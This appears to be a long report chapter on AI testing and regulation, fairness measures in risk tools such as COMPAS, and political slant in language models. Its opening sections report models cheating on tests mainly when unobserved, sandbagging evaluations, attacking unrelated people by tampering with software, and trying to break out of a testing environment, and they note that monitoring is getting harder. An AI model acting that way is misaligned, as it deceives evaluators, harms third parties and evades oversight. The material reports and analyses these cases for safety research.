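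In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a test with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. After peralice added one line saying that the test was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The two results may be compatible, because peralice's line reveals both that the model is being tested and that the test is about behaviour. Peralice spent a couple of days on this work, used a single environment, and calls it very tentative. Still, on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat about as much as other recent models, which suggests that its excellent results on obvious traps made it look better behaved than it is.

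A model that recognizes it is being tested can also perform differently on tests of ability. In some experiments, models have done worse in an evaluation than they could have, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A model that sandbagged a test for dangerous skills would seem less capable than it was.

Models also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack people unconnected to the task by tampering with software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

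Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a test seriously even when the model has written that nothing in it is real. This is sound advice, and it means that failing a test is still evidence against a model that recognises tests, even though passing is weaker evidence in its favour than it used to be.

Watching models in use, which evaluators could rely on more, is also becoming harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) draws on the institute's own tests of unreleased models and warns that several properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these changes came faster than they had expected.

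### Acting early or acting late

Governments must decide what to do before the evidence is firm. If they act early, they may impose ineffective or harmful rules, which can be hard to remove. If they wait, AI may cause harm before they act. Bengio and colleagues call this the *evidence dilemma*.

David Collingridge described the same problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that when a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which worried most about the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

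AI is hard to regulate both early, before it is clear how the technology will develop, and late, after it is widely used. Some governments made developers' duties depend on how much computing power they used to train a model. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, which such a threshold does not count. Meanwhile, a small number of models now support services in health care, finance and education. A fault in one model can spread to all the services that use it, and withdrawing the model would disrupt everyone who depends on it.

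Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was that governments, which are bound to make mistakes, should prefer decisions they can quickly recognise as wrong and easily reverse. AI meets that standard fairly well in one respect, because a developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers far more easily than a country can rebuild its roads. Facchini found that providers already retire models within a year. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its parameters, so publishing them calls for stronger evidence beforehand.

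Governments can also pay for evidence or require it, instead of waiting for it to arrive as the dilemma assumes they must. A rule that makes developers report accidents is a small burden if the danger turns out to be small, and it gives the government better grounds for its next decision.

### Learning from use

The best reply to the weaknesses of testing is that testing need not be the only form of oversight. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. Monitoring avoids the problem of sample size. A failure that occurs in 3 of every 10,000 uses might not appear in 10,000 tests, but at a billion uses a day it would happen three or four times a second.

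Someone still has to recognise a failure, and a wrong drug dose is harder to spot than a crash because it looks like any other answer. User conversations are also private, and OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see them. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 as a substitute. Using these chats, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Their estimates of how often a model would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 using OpenAI's private data. An outside body could use public chats for a rough check on a chatbot, but nobody has shown that this would work for agents.

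A *staged release* limits the damage a model can do while people learn how it behaves. If a developer first offers a model to 10,000 people who each use it ten times a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would cause about 30 failures on the first day instead of 300,000, and the developer could then halt the release. OpenAI did something similar with its own staff, pausing their use of a new model for long tasks after several incidents. It turned the incidents into tests and found that improving the model's results on them also made it safer in real work. This is encouraging evidence that tests based on real incidents can predict how a model will behave in use, but it is the developer's own account, and such tests cover only the kinds of failure that have already occurred. Small early groups are also unlikely to reveal harms that build up slowly, and a company that widens access cautiously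 may lose customers to one that does not.

Incident reports let companies learn from one another's accidents. Bengio and colleagues say that the shortage of such reports makes it hard to know how well current safety practices work. Reports alone are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because they don't record how many times a system was used. Someone like the refused loan applicant may also never learn that there was anything to report.

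A *safety case* combines these kinds of evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer or deployer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The approach puts the burden of proof on the company and lets a regulator see which parts of the argument depend on tests.

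Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to answer customers' emails and claims that the agent will never leak a card number. The shop could point to 10,000 tests without a leak, but the claim would have every weakness of those tests. Or it could keep the card numbers on a separate computer that the agent cannot reach. An inspector can check this separation without understanding the model, and it works whether or not the model can tell when it is being tested.

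Safety cases also have weaknesses. The company seeking approval writes the argument, and there is no established procedure for checking, before a model is released, its developer's decision that the risk is acceptable. Separating a model from outside systems doesn't prevent bad advice, because the output itself does the harm. That separation also gets harder to guarantee as agents gain more access. In another UK AISI evaluation, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model kept looking for a way to cheat. It eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert and did no damage, but a safety case for that test would probably have included the claim that the model could not get out.

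## Value judgements in the design of a decision system

With better tests, a regulator would know how often a system makes each kind of mistake, but not how many of each kind to accept. Anyone who turns a prediction into a decision has to choose those limits, and the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

### How sure is sure enough

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), by the philosopher Richard Rudner, is the best-known version of what is now called the argument from inductive risk. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements when they do science, not only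 when they choose what to study.

Richard Rudner compared a drug that may contain a lethal amount of poison with a batch of belt buckles that may be defective. We would need stronger evidence to accept the drug than to accept the buckles. Statistical conventions involve the same kind of judgement. Researchers who test at the 5% level accept that when there is no effect, they will still report an effect in one test out of twenty, and no calculation shows that this is the right rate.

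Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research, such as deciding whether a borderline slide of rat liver shows a tumour. Isaac Levi had objected that only decisions about how to act require value judgements, and that scientists as such need only decide what to believe. His objection may hold for pure science, but it hardly applies to a system used to decide whether to refuse loans or keep defendants in jail.

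For such a system, the argument leads to the same rule as for trials, which can be rewritten as a threshold for the probability. Suppose a model estimates that a borrower will default with probability p. Let M be the harm of a miss (lending to someone who defaults) and F the harm of a false alarm (refusing someone who would have repaid), and suppose that correct decisions do no harm. Refusing has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and lending has an expected harm of p × M. Refusal is the better choice when

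p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the bank should refuse anyone whose risk is above 10%. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The bank would therefore refuse an applicant with a 30% risk under the first view of the harms and lend to her under the second, although the evidence about her is the same.

People disagree widely about these harms. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites criminal justice estimates that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. With the formula, these ratios give thresholds of about 28% and 6%. Courts also get lopsided feedback about their mistakes. A judge may well hear about a released defendant who commits another crime, but cannot learn which jailed defendants would have stayed out of trouble.

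### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of Rudner's reasoning but argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so any single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong for one of them. If the scientist gives both the doctor and the vet the probability, each can apply a suitable threshold.

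This is good advice for the developer of a model that many organisations use. An insurer might use a fraud score to decide when to ask for receipts, and a bank might use it to decide when to close an account. A threshold built into the product would suit at most one of them.

Rudner had anticipated the objection. He wrote that reporting a probability of 80% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He also admitted that his view had difficulties that might be fatal. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, and it does not resemble science as people know it, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a degree of confidence. Rudner's reply is more persuasive as a practical point than as a logical one. Few people expect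 a risk score to be exact, but somebody has to decide whether a model's probabilities are reliable enough to release, and that depends on how people will use them.

Many systems also act on a probability without passing it to a person. Software that blocks a card payment in a fraction of a second, for example, must have the threshold in its code. Even when a person makes the decision, suppliers often add their own judgement of the score. COMPAS labels defendants' risk scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

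### Choices that come before the probability

Developers make value judgements long before there is any probability to report, which is a more serious problem for Jeffrey's division of labour. *On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) applies the literature on inductive risk to machine learning and argues that designing a system involves trade-offs that reflect values, much as human decision-making does. The choices of target, data and model all involve such trade-offs.

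Tools like COMPAS predict reoffending, which nobody can observe directly. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* defines it as a new offence that led to a jail booking, usually within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. That measures contact with the police as well as crime. Two people who behave identically can have different records if one lives where the police patrol more often. Choosing arrests to stand for crime is the same sort of decision as choosing cost to stand for illness in the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

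Designers must decide whether a risk score should take sex into account, and more data would not show which choice is fairer. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with the same rating. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, sold a separate test for women, but the county in the study did not use it. A score that ignores sex overstates the risk that women pose, while one that includes it rates a man worse than a woman with the same history because he is a man.

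The choice of model also matters. Marx and colleagues found that equally accurate models often give different predictions for the same person, so the developer may have no single probability to report.

Jeffrey could rightly reply that a properly labelled number is still a statement of fact. "A 60% chance of being booked into jail again within two years" is true or false whatever anyone's values are, which is a reason to insist on such labels. But a judge has to decide whether a defendant is a danger to the public, and whoever chose jail bookings as the outcome to predict has already made part of that decision. Eaglin concludes in *Constructing Recidivism Risk* that developers of sentencing tools make judgements about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment "in the absence of law".

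### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and compared them with later criminal records. In its main tables, which cover 7,214 defendants, it counted anyone with a medium or high score as flagged. Of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45% had been flagged, compared with 23% of the white ones. Of the white defendants who did reoffend, 48% had received a low score, compared with 28% of the Black ones.

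Northpointe replied that flagged Black and white defendants reoffended at similar rates. In ProPublica's own figures, the rates were 63% for flagged Black defendants and 59% for flagged white defendants. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and Chouldechova sets out the main ones.

| Measure | What must be equal in both groups | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
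| Predictive parity | Share of flagged people who reoffend (the positive predictive value, or PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| Error rate balance | Share of non-reoffenders who are flagged (the false positive rate, or FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Error rate balance | Share of reoffenders who are not flagged (the false negative rate, or FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Statistical parity | Share of all defendants who are flagged | 59% | 35% |

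*Calibration* is related to predictive parity but stricter. It requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of their group, and COMPAS roughly satisfied it. Other researchers prefer *individual fairness*, which requires similar predictions for similar people and so depends on what counts as similar.

A judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know how likely that person is to reoffend, which is what predictive parity concerns. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of being flagged anyway. ProPublica wrote in its answer to Northpointe that the company's case looked very different from the viewpoint of people wrongly classified as future criminals.

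The right measure also depends on what happens to those who are flagged. Chouldechova shows that if a flag adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average penalty for non-reoffenders differs between groups by that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added ten months, the 21-point gap in Broward County would mean that Black defendants who would not have reoffended served about two months more on average than similar white defendants. But if a flag led to drug treatment or help finding work, the people harmed would be those the tool missed, and white reoffenders would have the stronger complaint.

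*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had included too many reoffenders in their data, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error makes flags look more reliable than they were, but it has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Some critics also thought the cut-off was too low and suggested counting only scores above 7, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at that cut-off too.

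### Why the measures conflict

The conflict is arithmetical and would arise with any imperfect tool. Take a group of N people and let p be its *base rate*, the share who reoffend. There are pN reoffenders, and the tool correctly flags all but the share it misses:

correct flags = pN × (1 − FNR)

Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false flags for each correct one:

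false flags = pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in both of the following groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
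|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reoffenders correctly flagged | 350 of 500 | 140 of 200 |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 150 of 500 | 60 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in the other group. The tool can produce this result without any information about group membership.

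In Broward County the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had its overall PPV and FNR in each group, then by the identity its false positive rates would have been about 42% and 26%, and most of the gap that ProPublica reported would have remained. Unless Northpointe could predict reoffending perfectly, it could not have removed the gap without making flags less reliable for one group or missing more reoffenders in the other. But the base rates come from police records, and if part of the difference between them reflects policing, the equal reliability that Northpointe defended is partly an equal ability to predict arrests.

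*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers on educational and employment tests found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2017 that when base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot be calibrated and also have the same average in both groups among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders. Smola and Smola show that any two of the three main families of measures (equal selection, equal errors and equal meaning of a score) conflict in the same way for any useful but imperfect score.

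They also prove that no finite checklist of measures can certify a system as fair, because if the two groups' data differ at all, some further measure will detect a difference. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because it treats every difference between the groups as possibly unfair, including ones no one would object to, such as a higher average age. Still, it shows that a regulator cannot avoid choosing between measures by demanding all of them.

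### Whether near-equality is good enough

Some researchers think the conflict between fairness measures matters little in practice, because nobody needs the measures to be exactly equal across groups. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum et al., 2023) counts the combinations of error rates, rounded to whole percentage points, that satisfy both predictive parity and error rate balance. It finds 3,640 combinations with no tolerance and 199,314 when each measure may differ by up to ten points between groups. With a tolerance of five points, many solutions remain as long as the groups' base rates are less than 20 points apart, and the paper reports that gaps of 10 to 15 points are common.

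In Broward County, where the base rates were 12 points apart, a tool could keep the gaps in PPV and both error rates to about five points. By Chouldechova's identity, it could have a PPV of 65% for Black defendants and 60% for white ones, false negative rates of 50% and 45%, and false positive rates of 28% and 23%. But this tool would miss half of the Black reoffenders, whereas COMPAS missed 28%. With COMPAS's own scores, a court could probably reach such figures only by setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants than for white ones, which many people would also call unfair.

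Bell and colleagues also searched for solutions in five real datasets, using an optimisation program to select people subject to the three measures and a fixed share of mistakes. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where men's and women's rates differed by 3.3 percentage points, the program found a solution regardless of how many people it had to select. For a Ukrainian school examination in German, where rural and urban pupils' rates differed by 18.4 points, it found none. It also failed for an examination in Ukrainian, where the gap between the sexes was only 6.4 points but few pupils of either sex had the predicted outcome. Because the program was given the actual outcomes, its successes prove that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it in advance. Combining categories, such as race and sex, tends to widen the gaps and make solutions rarer.

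Other work comes closer to a usable method. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) adjusts a finished model's predictions so that three conflicting fairness measures are all nearly satisfied, and reports little loss of performance. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed. If borrowers become more reliable because a lending rule rewards them for it, a designer can find a rule that satisfies both predictive parity and error rate balance. To use this result, a lender would need to know how each group responds to the rule, and defendants may not respond to a cut-off at all.

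The counterclaim is therefore right about many ordinary cases. If two groups' base rates are close, a regulator can reasonably demand near-equality on several measures, and a company that says this is impossible should have to prove it. This is consistent with Smola and Smola's finding that approximate fairness reduces predictive power more as base rates move apart. But someone still has to choose how large a gap to tolerate. A five-point tolerance, for example, would allow false positive rates of 2% and 7%, even though the second group's rate is three and a half times the first's.

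### Who chooses the measure

Suppose the law requires a bank to treat ethnic groups fairly but doesn't define fairness. The bank tests its system on past loans and reports that a high-risk rating is equally reliable for every group. The regulator finds from the same results that, among borrowers who repaid, the system would have refused a much larger share of one group than of another. Both findings are correct, and the bank cannot know whether it has obeyed the law until someone chooses a measure of fairness.

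The choice of fairness measure also affects what an inspector can check. An inspector can test for statistical parity by comparing approval rates between groups in the bank's decisions. The other measures require knowing who would have repaid, which the bank never learns about people it refused. Statistical parity is therefore the easiest standard to enforce, but it may not be the right one for lending.

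American employment law has made such a choice openly, in a rule that employers and campaigners can read and dispute. Under the four-fifths rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a selection rate for a protected group that is less than 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of adverse impact. The decision to compare selection rates rather than rejection rates matters. An employer that accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another easily satisfies the rule, although it rejects the second group five times as often. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that the ratio has since become a convention across research on fairness. An audit of a medical or lending system may therefore use a figure chosen for hiring without anyone having considered whether it is appropriate there.

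Technical standards, such as those that specify "fairness" under the EU's AI Act, can hide the choice more thoroughly. Requiring equal error rates looks like an engineering decision, but it means rejecting the position Northpointe defended, just as requiring calibration means rejecting ProPublica's. In American sentencing, suppliers mostly make the choice. The states decide whether to adopt a tool, but Rost found no body that monitors these tools across states and no systematic way of reporting their errors. The limits the Wisconsin court set in *Loomis* cover how judges use the scores, not which errors a tool may make.

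Before legislators choose a fairness measure, they need to know what drawbacks each one would have in a given use. Engineers can tell them which combinations of error rates are attainable, if the engineers report more than one measure and use realistic data. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes research in which adjusting hiring data to equalise base rates appeared to achieve parity on the usual measures, but data from audit studies still showed a disparity of about 10%.

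Rudner thought scientists could remain objective by being precise about their value judgements. For the bank, this would mean publishing how it weighs a wrongly refused applicant against a bad loan, which measure of fairness it uses, and how large a gap between groups it accepts. A regulator or legislature could then overrule any of these choices it disagreed with.

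## Values in the outputs of language models and their influence on users

Nobody can set out the main value judgements in a language model on a single page, as a bank can for its lending system. When a user asks whether a city should cap rents, a model writes several paragraphs, and values affect which facts come first, which objections appear and whether the answer ends with a recommendation. Developers shape all of these details through their choices in training, though they do not choose them one by one.

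### How values get into a model

Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text, and some people write far more text than others. Developers also filter the text, for example to remove hate speech, and must define what to remove. Yet the choice of text may not explain most of the political lean that researchers find in finished models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites research in which models were near the political centre after pre-training and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions.

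Much of that later training relies on human ratings. Raters see two answers to a question and pick the better one. From many such choices, the developer fits a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r so that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If 60% of raters prefer A, the two scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by e^(0.4/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often ends up giving A about 98% of the time.

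A view held by a modest majority of raters can therefore appear in nearly all of the model's answers, so it matters who the raters are. Barmettler cites Santurkar and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback shifted models' opinions towards those of liberal, higher-income Americans.

Written principles are a more open way to instil values. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document about how they should behave and why. Anthropic calls it a crucial part of training but warns that the models' outputs may not always match it. Anthropic's earlier post *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains one way to turn principles into behaviour. The company writes down character traits, such as discussing politics without revealing whether one is liberal or conservative, and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that better fit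 them.

On politics, the constitution tells Claude to give balanced information and not to offer its opinions unless asked, as most professionals dealing with the public do. Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Somebody still has to decide where consensus exists, and people often disagree about that. Anthropic concedes that its approach to ethics is not fully neutral, and aims for judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". Outsiders can object to the document's contents because it is published, but they have no vote on them.

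Deployers can then change much of this. The constitution says that, within limits, Claude should generally go along with a business that wants different political defaults, so a campaign group could build a partisan assistant on the same model. Deployers usually do this with a *system prompt*, instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. Changing one takes minutes and needs no retraining. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions.

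### Three ways to measure slant

Many researchers give models the political questionnaires that pollsters give to people. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) did so with six leading models, varied what the person asking said about themselves, and collected 30,990 responses. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of the 500 survey questions that most divide the American parties. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14% and 43%. A matching introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85% and 93%.

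The models also seemed to treat the plain questionnaire as coming from someone on the left. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a questionnaire captures both a model's reaction to an imagined questioner and any lean of its own. They do not dismiss the lean, which appeared on all three of their questionnaires. Users who never mention their politics may well get the same answers that the plain questionnaire produced.

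The form of the question also affects the results. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that a model told to agree or disagree cannot reply that both sides have good arguments, so the format may create some of the measured lean. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages and found that wording, language and answer format could all shift the scores.

Barmettler gave 66 models the policy questions that Swiss parliamentary candidates answer before elections, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members. The models generally agreed most with the left-wing parties. But when he gave leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote, the majority agreed most with parties of the centre and centre-right.

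Barmettler takes this as a sign that the leftward lean may not extend beyond abstract questions. Another possible explanation is that the models had partly memorised the results, most of which were public long before training. GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 97.9% of votes. Memorisation would make a model look centrist, because centrist parties are often on the winning side. A fairer test would use referendums that had not happened yet.

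A second method is to ask people to judge ordinary answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the replies. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that users saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Democrats also saw this slant, but less strongly than Republicans. Users perceived the most slant in OpenAI's models, four times as much as in Google's. When the researchers told models to be neutral, users found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

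These ratings measure perception, so an accurate answer that one party dislikes may seem slanted, as Hall acknowledges. The study mostly avoided this problem by asking about disputes over values, such as the death penalty, but the method would be risky for questions of fact.

Developers also test their own models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic covered from five political angles ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A second model scored the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Bias was low on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and strongly worded liberal questions produced the most. The GPT-5 models showed about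 30% less bias than their predecessors.

OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, almost a tenth of those could be biased. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, did the scoring.

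Anthropic gave models pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending Republican health policy, and checked whether the two answers were equally thorough. Over 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the answers, and GPT-5's scores for the same answers agreed with Claude's 92% of the time. Human scorers in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right, since they may share a slant.

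A Washington Post analysis of newer models, reported in 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), found that GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of about 29 sensitive topics. Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning views 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time, and never gave only right-leaning views. A larger study of people's reactions, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), found that the default answers of four out of five models won more approval from liberals than from conservatives. The exception was Grok, for which results depend heavily on the method used.

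| Method | xAI models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings of slant, reported by Harrison | Those available by spring 2025 | Second-strongest left slant of eight companies |
| Paired requests, by Anthropic | Grok 4 | Even-handed in 96% of pairs |
| Approval from each side, by Stray and colleagues | Grok 4.1 | No overall liberal lean |
| Swiss referendums, by Barmettler | Grok 4.20 | Voted No in 45 of 48, on progressive and conservative proposals alike |

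Some of the disagreement may reflect real changes between model versions. But the methods also measure different things, and a model can treat two essay requests equally while its unprompted answers still favour one side. Most of the evidence suggests that most models' default answers to American value questions lean left. It does not support a single score for how far left a model leans, especially not one that applies to every user and language.

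### When balance, silence and accuracy conflict

People who ask for a neutral model may want it to give both sides, to stay out of politics, or to stick to the facts. For many questions, though not all, these amount to the same thing.

If a user asks whether vaccines cause autism, an answer that gives each side equal space is misleading, because large studies have found no link. Refusing to answer can also mislead. In 2024, Google's and Microsoft's chatbots declined to say who had won the 2020 American presidential election, which avoided an argument but implied that a settled result was still in dispute.

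Facts alone cannot settle whether a country should keep the death penalty. Westwood and colleagues received a response from one Alibaba model stating that abolition "promotes fairness", with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. Such a response can be one-sided even if everything in it is true. Part of the debate is factual, however. People dispute whether executions deter murder, and a model has to assess the strength of the evidence to describe that argument fairly.

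*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) applies separate standards to plain factual questions, requests to argue one side, questions with a false premise and questions about what ought to happen. The standards, which senior experts wrote, also penalise false equivalence between strong and weak evidence. Separate standards are more sensible than a single rule, but people can still disagree about which one applies to a prompt. For example, some people regard "Is a fetus a person?" as a question of fact and others as a question of value.

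A model can also be balanced by saying almost nothing. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes answers that list points from both sides and end by saying the matter "remains a significant debate". It therefore scores helpfulness as well as neutrality, and calls for answers that combine the perspectives into a meaningful assessment. But an assessment of the death penalty is likely to favour one side, and Anthropic trains its models to avoid taking sides on such subjects. Developers have to decide whether it is worse for an answer to say too little or to favour a side.

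Even the rule that a model should judge an argument without regard to who makes it is less neutral than it seems. Loi (2026) reports in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* that the model GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average strength of 0.64 when the text named the College Republicans as its source, and 0.36 when it named the anti-war group CODEPINK. A civil-rights argument scored about the same under both names. The gap looks like bias, because the quality of a fixed text should not depend on its named source.

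Loi argues that ignoring sources altogether would also be a mistake. Readers often cannot check a claim themselves, so who makes it can be useful evidence, as when a conservative institute departs from its usual position to support a carbon tax. He wants developers to state when a source should count and to apply that rule equally to all sides. A model could then report separately how good the argument is and how far to trust the person making it.

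### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can be fully neutral, because neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. The midpoint between left and right is also a political position, that of moderates, and taking no position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a system was neutral either, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. They add that the training data and raters carry biases, and that a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer.

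These arguments rule out neutrality of effect, but people usually expect less. A court interpreter affects who wins a case but can still be neutral by translating both sides with equal care. Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality comes in degrees and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Approximation | What a system does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Users may miss information they need, such as their legal rights |
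| Avoidance | Gives related facts without answering | Stating the current school budget may seem to endorse it |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | Labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer may still sway people |
| Uniform neutrality | Answers everyone in the same way | Users cannot get an answer that suits them |
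| Reflective neutrality | Matches each user's own outlook | It can reinforce what people already think |
| System transparency | Discloses the slant of the whole system | The slant remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | Leaves users to choose among systems with different slants | People may choose the one that agrees with them |

Some kinds of neutrality conflict directly. A model that changes its answers for a conservative Republican, as all six did in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, fails at uniform neutrality but moves closer to reflective neutrality. If a regulator demanded "neutrality" without saying which kind, its rule could be read as either requiring or forbidding this behaviour.

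Stray and colleagues reply with a definition that anyone can test. They ask people on both sides of an issue whether they approve of an answer. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. Of those left, the most neutral is the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Suppose 80% of supporters of gun control and 40% of opponents approve of one answer, 65% of each group approve of another, and 30% of each approve of a refusal. The refusal is discarded because the second answer has higher approval from both groups. The second answer is then the most neutral, since its approval is equal on both sides while the first has a gap of 40 points.

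The researchers tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues, using questions adapted from Reddit posts. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs did best most often. Approval of these answers differed between the sides by less than five percentage points on average. It was also less than ten points below people's approval of answers that took their own side. A company might therefore lose few customers if its model gives balanced answers.

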